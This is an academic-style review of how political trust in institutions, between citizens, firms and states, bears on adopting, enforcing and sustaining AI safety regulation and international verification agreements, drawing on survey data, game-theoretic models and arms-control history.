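# Political trust in institutions and the feasibility of AI safety regimes

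## What political trust is and where AI oversight might depend on it

Political trust is the expectation that a political institution will act competently and in one's interest without constant supervision. The institution may be a parliament, a court, a regulator or an international agency, and citizens, companies and other governments may all trust or distrust it. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that a government few people trust will struggle to get people to obey its decisions.

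That argument has a new application in advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A state that wants to limit the dangers of the most capable AI systems has to pass rules, get companies to follow them, inspect for compliance, and keep the rules in place when governments change. Low trust might cause the effort to fail at any of these steps. It might also help, since people who distrust AI companies may call for stricter rules. Or interests and state power could decide most of the outcome, regardless of trust.

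### Trust, legitimacy and satisfaction

Weinberg (2022), in *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic*, describes trust as a favourable judgement of someone's competence, benevolence and integrity that makes a person willing to be vulnerable to them. Trust in this sense is always placed in a particular person or institution, in a particular context. For example, someone can trust the courts but not parliament, or trust a food agency on salmonella but not on pesticides.

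Legitimacy is the belief that an institution has the right to exercise its authority, whether or not one likes a given decision. A company may distrust its regulator, thinking it slow and badly informed, but still consider it legitimate because parliament gave it the power to impose fines. Another company may trust a private testing laboratory's skill but deny that the laboratory has the right to give it orders.

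The standard vocabulary for these attitudes comes from the political scientist David Easton, who distinguished specific from diffuse support in the 1960s and revised the distinction in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support* (1975). Specific support is approval of a minister, a policy or a year's economic record, and it rises and falls with results. Diffuse support is attachment to the political system and its principles, which Easton compared to a reservoir of goodwill that lets people put up with decisions they dislike. According to the lecture notes *Political Support*, he divided diffuse support into legitimacy and trust. Later writers have placed trust between specific and diffuse support. Devine (2024), in *Does Political Trust Matter*, calls it a "mid-range" attitude, more general than approval of a president and less general than belief in democracy.

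The reservoir of goodwill, if it exists, would help a new regulator keep public support after its first mistakes. Menzner and Schweizer (2026), in *The Underlying Structure of Political Support*, looked for it in 29 rounds of a German survey that questioned the same people repeatedly between October 2016 and October 2024. Satisfaction with the chancellor and the government swung more than deeper attitudes, as Easton would have expected. But people with a record of satisfaction had scarcely more protection against a later disappointment than anyone else, and a change in almost any one attitude tended to predict changes in the others. The evidence comes from one country and concerns national politics, but it suggests that an AI regulator should not count on general goodwill towards the state to protect it after a public failure.

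Satisfaction with the current government is easy to mistake for political trust. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), a Pew Research Center compilation, breaks down Americans' answers by party. In May 2024, under President Biden, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. In September 2025, under President Trump, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did. The question therefore largely measures approval of the sitting president. Partisanship does not explain everything, though, because even in the president's own party only about a third expressed trust in 2024 and about a quarter in 2025.

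Trust in AI products, meaning willingness to rely on what a system produces, need not follow trust in the state. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark, where 67% of people tend to trust the national parliament, with Romania, where 25% do. Romanians nonetheless trusted AI slightly more, at 4.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 for Danes. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, and the Romanian sample contained too many young, urban graduates. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites contrary evidence from Taiwan, where low trust in government and business went with low trust in AI, and from cross-national research with similar findings. Confidence in the bodies that develop and regulate AI may connect the two kinds of trust. It was the strongest predictor of trust in AI in the global survey that supplied the AI figures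 for *Uneven Use, Similar Trust*, and it is distinct from confidence in parliament.

### Distrust and watchful mistrust

Scholars increasingly distinguish between two ways of not trusting an institution. Distrust is the expectation of harm or betrayal, while mistrust is caution combined with scrutiny. Weinberg measured trust, distrust and mistrust towards British members of parliament (MPs) by surveying the same people in April 2020 and December 2021. Agreeing that MPs do their best to represent other people counted as trust, agreeing that they forget their election promises counted as distrust, and double-checking what they say counted as mistrust. Over those twenty months of the pandemic, average trust fell by 13%, distrust rose by 7%, and mistrust hardly changed. These different changes suggest that the three are separate attitudes.

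The political scientist Pippa Norris goes further and argues that trust has no value in itself. According to *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), an abstract of her lecture to the World Association for Public Opinion Research, she thinks trust is worth having only where an institution deserves it through competence, integrity and impartiality. Sceptics judge an institution by its past performance and its safeguards against dishonesty, whereas cynics underrate it and the credulous overrate it. Norris thinks scholars have worried too little about the credulous.

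Norris's data, from surveys in more than 100 societies, support part of this. According to a review of her book, *In Praise of Skepticism* (2023), trust rises with the measured quality of government in countries where information circulates freely, but not in authoritarian ones. The reviewer objects to calling people "credulous" when their state controls everything they can read. With AI, even citizens of open societies may lack the information they would need to be sceptical in Norris's sense, because much of what a regulator learns about a powerful model will be a commercial or military secret.

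Mistrust is also much less of an obstacle to oversight than distrust. Verification (checking by inspection or measurement that a party is doing what it promised) exists for parties who are wary of each other, but a party that expects betrayal may refuse to let inspectors in at all. Ordinary polls cannot distinguish mistrust from distrust because, as Devine points out, their questions are almost exclusively about trust, so a low score may reflect either caution or hostility.

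### What an AI safety regime has to achieve

An AI safety regime is the set of rules, testing, monitoring, enforcement and international agreements meant to limit serious harm from advanced AI. In a complete regime, a law would say which systems it covers and what their developers must do. Technical staff would test those systems before and after release, and developers would report accidents. A regulator could demand documents, impose fines or stop a release, and agreements between states would keep companies from escaping the rules by moving abroad. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 provides several of these parts for EU countries.

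An AI safety regime is feasible only if it gets through four stages. Adoption means that a legislature passes the rules or states sign the agreement. Compliance means that firms do what the rules require, even where nobody is checking. Access means that inspectors can enter offices and data centres and examine the models. Survival means that the regime outlasts elections, scandals, lobbying and the departure of an important member. Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next, since firms may evade a popular law, and a regime that has worked well for years can lose its funding.

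Trust can matter in four relationships. The first is between citizens and regulators. Few people can examine an AI model themselves, so the public has to rely on an agency's judgment that a system is safe enough to release. According to *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), a survey report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 42% of people across 33 mostly wealthy democracies think it likely that their government would regulate new technologies such as AI appropriately.

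How candid firms are with regulators depends partly on trust. Suppose a developer's own tests show that a new model can help an amateur break into computer networks. The developer will report this more readily if it expects the regulator to keep the details confidential and not to punish it for reporting them. The regulator also has to judge whether the developer has told it everything.

States face a similar choice about whether to trust international bodies and each other. If an international agency asked to inspect a country's largest data centre, the government would want to be sure that the inspectors would not pass its secrets to a rival. Two governments that agreed to limit the computing power used to train new models would each have reason to fear that the other was secretly training a larger one.

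Opinion surveys cover only one group in this scheme, the citizens. Company directors, inspectors and foreign ministries may think quite differently, and their views could matter more for access to a data centre. But the claim that trust is collapsing, which makes the subject urgent, rests almost entirely on surveys of the public.

### How surveys measure trust

The longest series on political trust comes from the United States, where pollsters have asked since 1958 how often people can "trust the government in Washington to do what is right". They count as trusting those who answer "just about always" or "most of the time". The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular poll, asks people whether they tend to trust an institution or tend not to. The OECD uses a scale from 0 to 10 and treats 6 and above as high or moderately high trust, 5 as neutral and anything lower as low or no trust.

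Measured levels of political trust depend considerably on how the question is worded. Pew found that 17% of Americans trusted their government in September 2025. The following spring, the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* put the figure at 27%, using the OECD's question. Respondents also interpret the same question differently. When Weinberg asked people whom they had been thinking of while answering questions about MPs, the largest group named MPs in general, but many named the government or the prime minister, and a smaller number named their own local member. More fundamentally, the psychology paper *Understanding the psychological nature and mechanisms of political trust* treats it as an open question whether the standard American and international survey questions measure trust at all, or mix it with satisfaction and confidence.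 Trends in answers to the same question therefore deserve more weight than comparisons of levels between different questions.

### Whether trust has fallen

*A crisis of political trust* (Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues, 2025) pools 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. It classifies every answer as trusting or not trusting, then uses statistical models to estimate the underlying trend across differently worded questions. It distinguishes trust in representative institutions (parliaments, governments and political parties) from trust in implementing institutions, which apply rules, such as the civil service, courts and police. Regulators are also implementing institutions, but the surveys did not ask about them.

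Trust in the two groups moved in different directions. The University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that across democracies, trust in parliament fell by about nine percentage points between 1990 and 2019, while trust in the police rose by about 13. The table adds the other institutions that have both an estimate of the change and a recent level.

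| Institution | Change in trust, 1990–2019, in percentage points, from Valgarðsson and colleagues | Share with high or moderately high trust in 2025, from the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| National government | −7.3 | 40% |
| Civil service | +5.2 | 45% |
| Courts and legal system | no clear trend | 54% |
| Police | +12.5 | 63% |

The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Using a second method on the same surveys, Valgarðsson and colleagues estimated that trust in parliament fell by 18 points, twice the first estimate. Trust in parliament declined in 36 democracies, including the United States, France, Brazil and South Korea, and rose in six: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, New Zealand and Ecuador. In Latin America, it rose until the early 2010s and then fell steeply.

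Other scholars see no general decline. Norris has long described the record as one of "trendless fluctuations", in which trust rises and falls with economies and governments, and her 2022 book reaches the same conclusion. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of institutions, years and countries. A study that averages parliaments with police forces will find little movement, and so will one that covers Western Europe and stops before the 2008 financial crisis. Valgarðsson and colleagues concede that more than half of the individual democracies in their data show no clear trend, but they argue for a decline because the falls far outnumber the rises and include several large and influential countries. That seems the better reading of the evidence, though it does not mean that trust is falling everywhere.

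Newer figures show a pause. In the 18 countries with data for all three rounds of the OECD survey, the share of people with high or moderately high trust in the national government fell from 43.2% in 2021 to 40.8% in 2023, then rose to 42.7% in 2025. The series is short, and it began during the pandemic, which had lifted trust in many places.

The United States, which did not take part, looks worse. In Bell's series, trust stood at 73% in 1958 and 77% in 1964, then fell to about a quarter by 1980. It recovered in the mid-1980s and again after the attacks of September 2001, when one poll recorded 60%. Since 2007 it has rarely reached 30%. Most of the American decline happened more than forty years ago, and Congress has created many regulatory agencies since the decline began.

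### Where an AI regulator fits

An AI regulator is an implementing body, and its closest comparison is probably the civil service, which people trust only slightly more than politicians, by five percentage points in the OECD figures. The regulator would start with a larger advantage over the politicians who set it up if people came to regard it as they regard courts or police. An advantage like the civil service's is also insecure, because Valgarðsson and colleagues found that trust in the civil service and the legal system within a country moved moderately in step with trust in parliament and government. Changes in trust in the police had little to do with changes in either.

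A new technical agency may also find it hard to win trust because of how people form their opinions of institutions. The OECD found that trust in the civil service depends heavily on ordinary dealings with it, such as whether a benefits claim or a passport application went well. Trust in the national government depends much more on whether people think it handles complex, long-term problems fairly and on good evidence. Few citizens will ever apply to an AI regulator for anything, so those who think about it at all are likely to judge it by the standards they apply to governments, and governments do poorly on those standards.

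A regulator also depends on parliament, which creates it, sets its mandate and budget, and can abolish it. Even an agency trusted by the companies it inspects could be abolished after an election. Falling trust in parliaments and governments therefore matters most directly for whether a regulator is created and survives, while trust in the regulator itself should matter more for whether companies comply and give it access.

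## Theories of how distrust blocks regulation, and how it creates demand for it

One theory predicts that falling trust in government makes new rules harder to adopt, because people who distrust the government oppose what it proposes. Another predicts more rules when trust in companies falls, because people turn to the government for protection. International relations scholars have added theories about how governments that distrust each other might still agree to limit something dangerous. Researchers developed these ideas while studying taxes, welfare, business permits and weapons, and most need some adapting before they apply to AI.

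### Trust as a shortcut

Most citizens cannot judge whether a complicated policy will work. The American political scientist Marc Hetherington argued in *Why Trust Matters* (2005) that they use trust as a heuristic, or mental shortcut, and judge the policy by whether they trust the government that would run it.

People rely more on trust as a shortcut when a policy asks them to give something up for a benefit that is uncertain or goes to others. Someone who expects to draw a state pension can support pensions without trusting the government, because the benefit is familiar and arrives every month. Hetherington used this difference to explain why American support for anti-poverty programmes and foreign aid weakened as trust fell, while pensions for the elderly stayed popular.

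The sacrifice can also be one of principle, as Thomas Rudolph and Jillian Evans argued in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending* (2005). Conservatives must go against their general belief in small government to support a new spending programme, and liberals do not, so trust should affect conservatives' opinions more. In *Trust and Taxpaying* (1998), John Scholz and Mark Lubell argued that people use trust as a shortcut in their behaviour as well as their opinions. Paying tax honestly makes sense for a citizen only if most others also pay and the government spends the money well. Nobody can check either condition, so people rely on a general impression of how the government and their fellow citizens have behaved.

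The argument can be written as an inequality. A citizen supports a policy if t > C/B, where B is the benefit to the citizen if the government carries the policy out properly, C is the burden the policy places on the citizen in any case, and t is the probability, in the citizen's view, that the government will carry it out properly. When the burden is a tenth of the benefit, anyone who gives the government more than a 10% chance is in favour, and that includes most people who would call themselves distrustful. When the burden is six tenths of the benefit, the citizen must put the chance above 60%. If a typical citizen's trust fell from 0.7 to 0.5, that citizen would stop supporting the policy with the larger burden but would still support the other.

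Many proposed AI rules look like little burden to the public. If a law requires developers to test their models before release, the developers pay for the testing and most voters will notice nothing, so distrust of government should have little effect on support. But a patient waiting for a diagnostic system that the regulator had delayed, or a small business whose software had become more expensive, would see the same law differently. The shortcut theory therefore predicts that trust in government will start to divide people over AI rules once they notice these burdens, and companies that oppose the rules have a strong incentive to publicize them.

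One weakness of the theory is that its inequality has the citizen compare the policy with zero, which treats doing nothing as harmless. Someone who thinks unregulated companies will cause serious damage is comparing the policy with something much worse, and may accept a regulator with a poor reputation. Research on how willing citizens are to bear real costs has to account for this, and for the possibility that liking a policy makes people trust the government that adopted it.

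### Why people who distrust business want regulation

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) uses a model to explain why people in countries with corrupt governments often want the government to do more. In the model, regulation is bad but unregulated business is worse.

In the model, people first become either "civic" or "uncivic". Civic people do not harm strangers for their own gain. Everyone can then either do routine work, which produces nothing extra, or start a business, whose output is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A business with an uncivic owner also does damage e to the rest of society, for instance by polluting or selling dangerous goods. Because e is greater than the average output of a half, the average uncivic business does more harm than good. Nobody can tell in advance which owners are uncivic.

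Voters choose between letting anyone open a business and requiring official permission. The officials come from the same population as everyone else. Civic officials apply the rule honestly, which in this simplified model means refusing every applicant, while uncivic officials sell permits. The most profitable bribe is one half, which only the more productive half of owners can afford and only uncivic owners will pay.

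If α is the share of civic people, society's total output net of damage is

- 1/2 − (1 − α)e without regulation, and
- (1 − α)² × (3/4 − e)/2 with regulation.

Suppose that e is 1. In a society with no civic people, free entry gives −0.5 and corrupt regulation gives −0.125. Corrupt regulation does better because the bribe keeps out half of the harmful businesses. A complete ban on business would give 0, so these voters would like even stricter control. In a fully civic society, free entry gives 0.5 and regulation gives 0, so voters have no reason to regulate. The two policies give the same result when about 46% of people are civic.

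The model by Aghion and colleagues has two self-sustaining outcomes, or equilibria. In one, people expect their neighbours to be uncivic and vote for regulation, which creates opportunities for bribery that uncivic people profit from. In the other, people expect civic neighbours and leave business unregulated, so nobody can earn a living from bribes. This second equilibrium is less secure than it sounds, because civic and uncivic people do equally well without regulation. To get a society in which everyone is civic, Aghion and colleagues have to add a small personal benefit from being civic.

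Their evidence covers up to 57 countries. They measured distrust mainly by the share of people who say one needs to be very careful in dealing with others, and compared it with several kinds of regulation. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries in the number of steps needed to open a business legally. It was also associated with price controls and, among 21 rich countries, strongly associated with state control of minimum wages. The link with rigid employment law was much weaker. The link with business permits held after they allowed for income, education and population, but disappeared among poor countries alone.

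In a 2006 survey of 28 post-communist countries, people who distrusted their government were about three percentage points more likely than others to say that a planned economy can be preferable to a market one. People who distrusted foreign companies were about eight points more likely to say so. These effects are modest, but the theory of trust as a shortcut predicts that people who distrust the government will reject a planned economy, since it gives the government far more power.

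The collapse of communism tested the other half of the model, in which regulation affects trust. Governments in low-trust societies suddenly gave up much of their control over business. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of other people and support for government ownership of firms both grew more in these countries than in established market economies, as the model predicts. The same decade also brought unemployment, inequality and the near-collapse of some states. The analysis adjusts for several of these changes, but statistical adjustment cannot fully separate the effect of deregulation from the effects of everything else that happened.

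The study is also limited as a guide to AI policy because it is mostly about trust in other people rather than in political institutions, although it found similar patterns for distrust of companies, courts and the civil service. The number of steps required to open a business is a poor proxy for a safety regime, since some steps protect the public and others mainly give officials a chance to collect bribes. The model also assumes that voters get the policy they want, but companies influence real legislatures too, and public demand for AI rules could remain unmet for years.

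### Weighing distrust of companies against distrust of the state

People who distrust strangers often distrust both companies and the government, so their general distrust alone is a poor guide to whether they want more regulation. Pitlik and Kouba (2015), in *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?*, analysed surveys of roughly 100,000 to 115,000 people in 37 OECD or EU countries. They found that the effect of general trust on support for intervention depends on a person's confidence in state actors and in major companies.

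A natural interpretation is that people compare the harm companies would do if left alone with the harm the government would do by interfering, and side with whichever of the two they fear less. On this view, someone with a low opinion of the government can still support an AI regulator if their opinion of AI companies is even lower. It also means that a scandal at a regulator and a scandal at an AI company would push support for regulation in opposite directions.

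The economist Pál Czeglédi doubts that people weigh trust in government evenly against trust in companies. He argues in *Public Choice* that they have a biased view of what government intervention costs society, so the two kinds of trust do not have equal and opposite effects. If he is right, subtracting one trust score from the other will predict attitudes to regulation poorly, and researchers should estimate the two effects separately.

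Distrust may also make opinions more extreme without moving them all in one direction. *Radical Distrust* (Pitlik and Rode, 2019), which uses data on up to 190,000 people in 68 democracies, found that people who trust others hold more moderate views on government intervention and redistribution. A distrustful public could then contain many people who want tight control of AI and many who want none. Average support would hide this division, and a legislature would find it harder to agree on a lasting compromise.

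### Trust between states

Governments considering a limit on AI development face a different problem than voters do, because no higher authority can make other governments keep their word. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the standard theory of this situation in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. By this definition, even a rival with a hostile ideology is trustworthy if it prefers joint restraint to getting ahead alone.

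Consider two states that can each either restrain the development of a dangerous technology or race ahead. For a trustworthy state, the results have these values:

| | The partner restrains | The partner races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 3 | −3 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a trustworthy partner will show restraint and an untrustworthy one will race. If p is the probability that the partner is trustworthy, restraint is worth 3p − 3(1 − p) on average, or 6p − 3. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is at least 0.8. Two states that both want restraint will race if each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is untrustworthy. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma.

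*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) gives a general formula for the trust threshold. It sets the value of mutual restraint at 1 and of mutual racing at 0. If g is the value of racing against a restrained partner and l is the loss from restraining alone, restraint is possible only if the chance of an untrustworthy partner is at most 1/(1 + l/(1 − g)). On this scale, the example above has g = 0.5 and l = 2, so that chance can be at most 0.2, which matches the trust threshold of 0.8. A technology that gives a decisive lead to whoever gets it first raises both g and l, so restraint requires more trust.

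Trust above the threshold does not guarantee restraint. If each state expects the other to race, both will race, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Acting in turn can help. Suppose one state moves first and the other copies what it sees. Racing then gives the first state no advantage, since the other will race too, and the threshold in the example falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. But if the second state mistakes restraint for racing one time in ten, the threshold rises to 0.74. If it does so more than about one time in six, going first requires more trust than acting at the same time.

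In the repeated version that Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse, two trustworthy states eventually learn to cooperate if both can see how each action looked to the other side. If those impressions stay private, an early misreading can trap them in permanent conflict, because each sees its own hostile moves as a response to the other's hostility. An inspection body that gave both governments identical reports could therefore be useful even if it never caught either one cheating.

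States can also try to build trust step by step. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that a risky gesture can reassure a suspicious partner if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. The gesture must be risky enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it just to exploit its partner later, but not so risky that even a trustworthy state would not dare. Kydd concluded that a suitable gesture always exists, however little the two sides trust each other at the start.

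Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this claim on 321 people, nearly all students, who played a two-round version of the game for money. The computer made each player either benign or hostile and told players only how likely their partner was to be benign. Medium stakes in the first round worked best, as Kydd's theory predicts. Cooperation at the smallest stakes revealed little, since benign players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated, compared with nearly 85% at the highest stakes. But initial trust mattered much more than the theory predicts. When players knew that only a third of partners were benign, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even with medium stakes. Students playing for a dollar are very different from governments with intelligence services and advisers, but the result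 is a reason to doubt that clever signalling can make up for very low trust.

### How inspection replaces trust, and what it costs

Inspection reduces the chance of the worst outcome in the example, being the only one to restrain. Suppose inspectors have a 0.75 chance of catching a racing partner in time. If they do, the restrained state can start racing too and receive 1 instead of −3. Its average result against an untrustworthy partner becomes 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3), which is 0. Restraint is now worth 3p and racing is still worth p + 1, so the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

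However, inspectors also see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. If exposing them lowers a state's payoff by 0.5, restraint is worth 3p − 0.5 and the threshold rises to 0.75. If it lowers the payoff by 1, the threshold reaches 1, so a state would have to be certain of its partner. More generally, if inspectors catch a racer in time with probability q and inspection lowers the payoff by c, the threshold is (4(1 − q) + c)/(5 − 4q).

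| Chance of catching a racer in time | Cost of exposed secrets | Trust needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

States need no trust if inspection is perfect and has no cost. But if the detection rate is 0.75 and the cost is above 0.6, they need more trust to accept an inspected agreement than to show restraint without inspection.

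In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms agreements fail because the monitoring they require may be so intrusive that it endangers the state under inspection. An agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the inspecting side will not use what it learns to attack or outbuild its partner. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. Coe and Vaynman reject the common view that states arm because they cannot trust each other not to cheat. They argue that with enough monitoring there is "no need for trust", since a state can always prove that it is keeping an agreement by opening its territory.

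The worked example treats the harm from exposed secrets as a fixed amount. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the harm comes from the inspecting state, which cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. So although the inspecting state no longer has to trust its partner to obey, the inspected state has to trust the inspector with its secrets.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing United Nations inspectors. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam, and inspecting his palaces would have revealed how his guards kept him safe. He had good reason to fear this, because the Central Intelligence Agency had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq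 was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so ordinary spying was enough to count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military planes, so limits on air power would have needed inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused inspections, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were.

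The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, shows that negotiators can sometimes make inspections less intrusive. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final version allowed continuous inspection at a single Soviet missile factory, using a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

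Kydd explains the improvement in relations at that time differently. He argues that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that an aggressive government would never have risked, which convinced even suspicious Americans that Soviet aims had changed. The two explanations are compatible, because better inspection reduced the trust that the treaty needed, while Gorbachev's conduct increased the trust available. The treaty alone is not enough to determine which contributed more, although Coe and Vaynman find that disputes over inspection delayed the negotiations after the two sides had agreed on the limits.

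Coe and Vaynman list ways to ease the problem. Better satellites and sensors let states monitor each other from a distance. Open societies have fewer secrets that an inspector might discover by accident. States can also have a third party do the monitoring and report only whether each side is complying, but both sides have to believe that it is impartial and that the rival's spies have not infiltrated it. An international AI agency would be such a third party, and its usefulness would depend on member states trusting it, even if they did not trust each other.

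The data centres that train the largest AI models are hard to hide because they are big and use enormous amounts of electricity. It is much harder to tell from outside what they are being used for, because the same chips can run a shopping site, a medical model or a military one. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how states generally want to restrain military competition in such technology without giving up valuable civilian uses. An inspector who examined a model closely enough to tell whether it was military might also learn how its developer had built it. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that states will find it easier to limit the number and size of data centres than to limit what anyone does with them.

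### Treaties that ask for little

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that a good record of compliance with a treaty does not necessarily show that its members trust each other or that its inspections work. States choose which treaties to sign, and they prefer those that require little change. If a treaty forbids only what its members did not intend to do, they will comply almost perfectly whether or not they trust each other.

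Downs, Rocke and Barsoom measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They expected deeper agreements to need stronger punishments, because the more a state gives up, the more it can gain by cheating while others obey. Their opponents believed that most violations come from unclear rules or a lack of administrative capacity, and that advice and negotiation can usually resolve them.

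The objection also applies to Coe and Vaynman's cases. If states mainly limit what they can already observe from a distance, the existing treaties are the easy ones, and their success is weak evidence of what would happen under a treaty that required intrusive inspection. The naval treaties did constrain the great powers, which spent less on large warships for over a decade but kept competing in other weapons.

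AI developers that already publish their safety policies could fully comply with an agreement to publish them without changing what they do. A limit on the computing power used for training would require more change if at least one member had been planning to exceed it. To find out how much an agreement had achieved, a researcher would need to know what its members had intended to do before they signed, and companies and governments have good reasons to keep those plans secret.

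### Telling the theories apart

The theories about citizens differ most in their predictions about people who distrust both the government and AI companies. If trust in government works as a shortcut, these people should turn against an AI rule the more they have to give up for it. If Aghion and colleagues are right, these people should keep supporting the rule, because they expect unregulated companies to do more damage than a bad regulator. Studying people who trust the government but distrust the companies can't show which theory is right, because both predict that this group will support the rule.

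A conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, could test both the shortcut theory and the demand theory. Researchers would measure trust in government and trust in AI companies separately, then vary the burden each proposed rule would place on the respondent, such as higher prices or a longer wait for new products. The shortcut theory would gain support if trust in government made little difference to support for proposals with no burden but a large difference when the burden was heavy. The demand theory would gain support if people who distrusted AI companies favoured strict rules whatever the burden, even if they also distrusted the government. Both patterns could appear together, in which case distrust would help an AI regime at the start and harm it later, when people began to bear the burden.

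A new method of inspecting AI systems that revealed very few secrets would provide the best test of these theories between states. If rival governments then signed a demanding agreement without trusting each other more than before, the main obstacle had been the secrets that inspection exposed, as Coe and Vaynman's theory implies. If they accepted the method only after one of them had made a risky concession, Kydd's account of reassurance would look stronger. If they still refused after both the new method and a concession, the most likely explanation would be that at least one of them preferred to race.

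## Citizens' trust, compliance and support for costly policies

Researchers have tested the effects of political trust mostly on ordinary citizens, whom governments ask to pay tax, stay at home in an epidemic or accept higher fuel prices. People who trust political institutions are slightly more willing to do these things and to support policies that require them. Experiments give reason to doubt that trust causes all of this difference.

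### How strong the relationship is

Devine's meta-analysis combined the results of earlier studies into average estimates. It covered 61 papers, selected from 9,139 and published between 1995 and 2022, that used political trust to predict an attitude or behaviour. These papers contain 329 estimates from about 3.6 million observations.

Devine expressed every estimate as a partial correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly, after adjusting for whatever else the original study took into account, such as age or education. For each estimate, the last column of the table shows the share of people who would score above average on the outcome if otherwise similar people were split into a more trusting half and a less trusting half, with one figure for each half. These figures assume that trust and the outcome both follow a bell curve.

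| Outcome | Partial correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval | Above average in the more and the less trusting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance and COVID-19 attitudes | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.23 | 54% and 46% |
| Support for environmental policy | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.15 | 53% and 47% |
| Support for more generous immigration policy | 0.09 | 0.04 to 0.14 | 53% and 47% |
| Support for government spending | 0.057 | 0.02 to 0.13 | 52% and 48% |

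The first row covers both compliance and attitudes to COVID-19. Devine combined them because so many papers on trust appeared during the pandemic, so there is no separate figure for obeying other laws.

Devine adopts a convention from economics under which a partial correlation below 0.07 is small and one above 0.33 is large. The figure for spending is therefore small, and the others are not far above the 0.07 threshold. Even so, they are not unusually small for political science. On the same scale, the effect of terrorist attacks on various political attitudes is 0.09 to 0.13, and ethnic diversity lowers people's trust in each other by only 0.025.

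Trust in parliament fell by 18 percentage points across democracies between 1990 and 2019, according to the higher of two estimates by Valgarðsson and colleagues. If half the public trusted parliament at the start, that is a fall of about half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people differ. Given a correlation of 0.09 between trust and support for an environmental policy, such a fall would reduce support from 50% to about 48%, even if the whole correlation came from trust's effect on support. The real loss could be greater, because survey questions measure trust imprecisely, which tends to make correlations look weaker than they are. But Devine also found signs that journals favor striking results, and suspects that trust's true relationships with support for spending and environmental policy are weaker than the published ones.

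People with little trust are also slightly less likely to vote (a correlation of 0.06 between trust and turnout) and slightly more likely to vote for parties that reject the mainstream (0.05). They are no more likely than others to protest or join a boycott. Devine concludes that distrustful citizens tend to withdraw from politics rather than put pressure on it. This complicates the theory that distrust creates demand for regulation, because legislators may never hear from many of the people who want protection.

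About 77% of the data come from studies that compared different people at one point in time, 17% from panels that questioned the same people repeatedly, and 6% from experiments. About 78% come from Europe or North America, so the averages are a poor guide to how citizens of China or India would respond to a new rule.

### What happened in the pandemic

COVID-19 was a favourable test of the theory of trust as a shortcut, because governments asked for large sacrifices when nobody knew how well the measures would work. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled 426 estimates from 67 studies with nearly 1.5 million observations. Trust correlated at 0.11 with compliance and at 0.10 with vaccination (including willingness to be vaccinated). Its strongest correlation was with belief in conspiracy theories, at −0.23. It had no consistent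 relationship with how dangerous people thought the virus was.

The results differed according to whom people trusted.

| | Correlation with vaccination | Correlation with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in public health authorities | 0.18 | 0.06, not clearly different from zero |
| Trust in government | 0.07 | 0.12 |

A plausible reason is that deciding on a vaccine means judging whether experts have tested it properly, while staying at home means accepting a government order that applies to everyone. Devine and colleagues suggest that health authorities should lead public communication about vaccines and governments should lead on rules of behaviour. Their evidence is only suggestive, because most of the studies behind it did not set out to compare institutions.

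Trust also helps only if the trusted person gives good advice. Americans who trusted President Trump were less likely to comply with health measures or accept vaccination, and more likely to believe conspiracy theories, whereas trust in other American institutions generally had the opposite associations. The shortcut theory predicts this, since people who rely on trust follow whoever they trust, even when the advice is bad.

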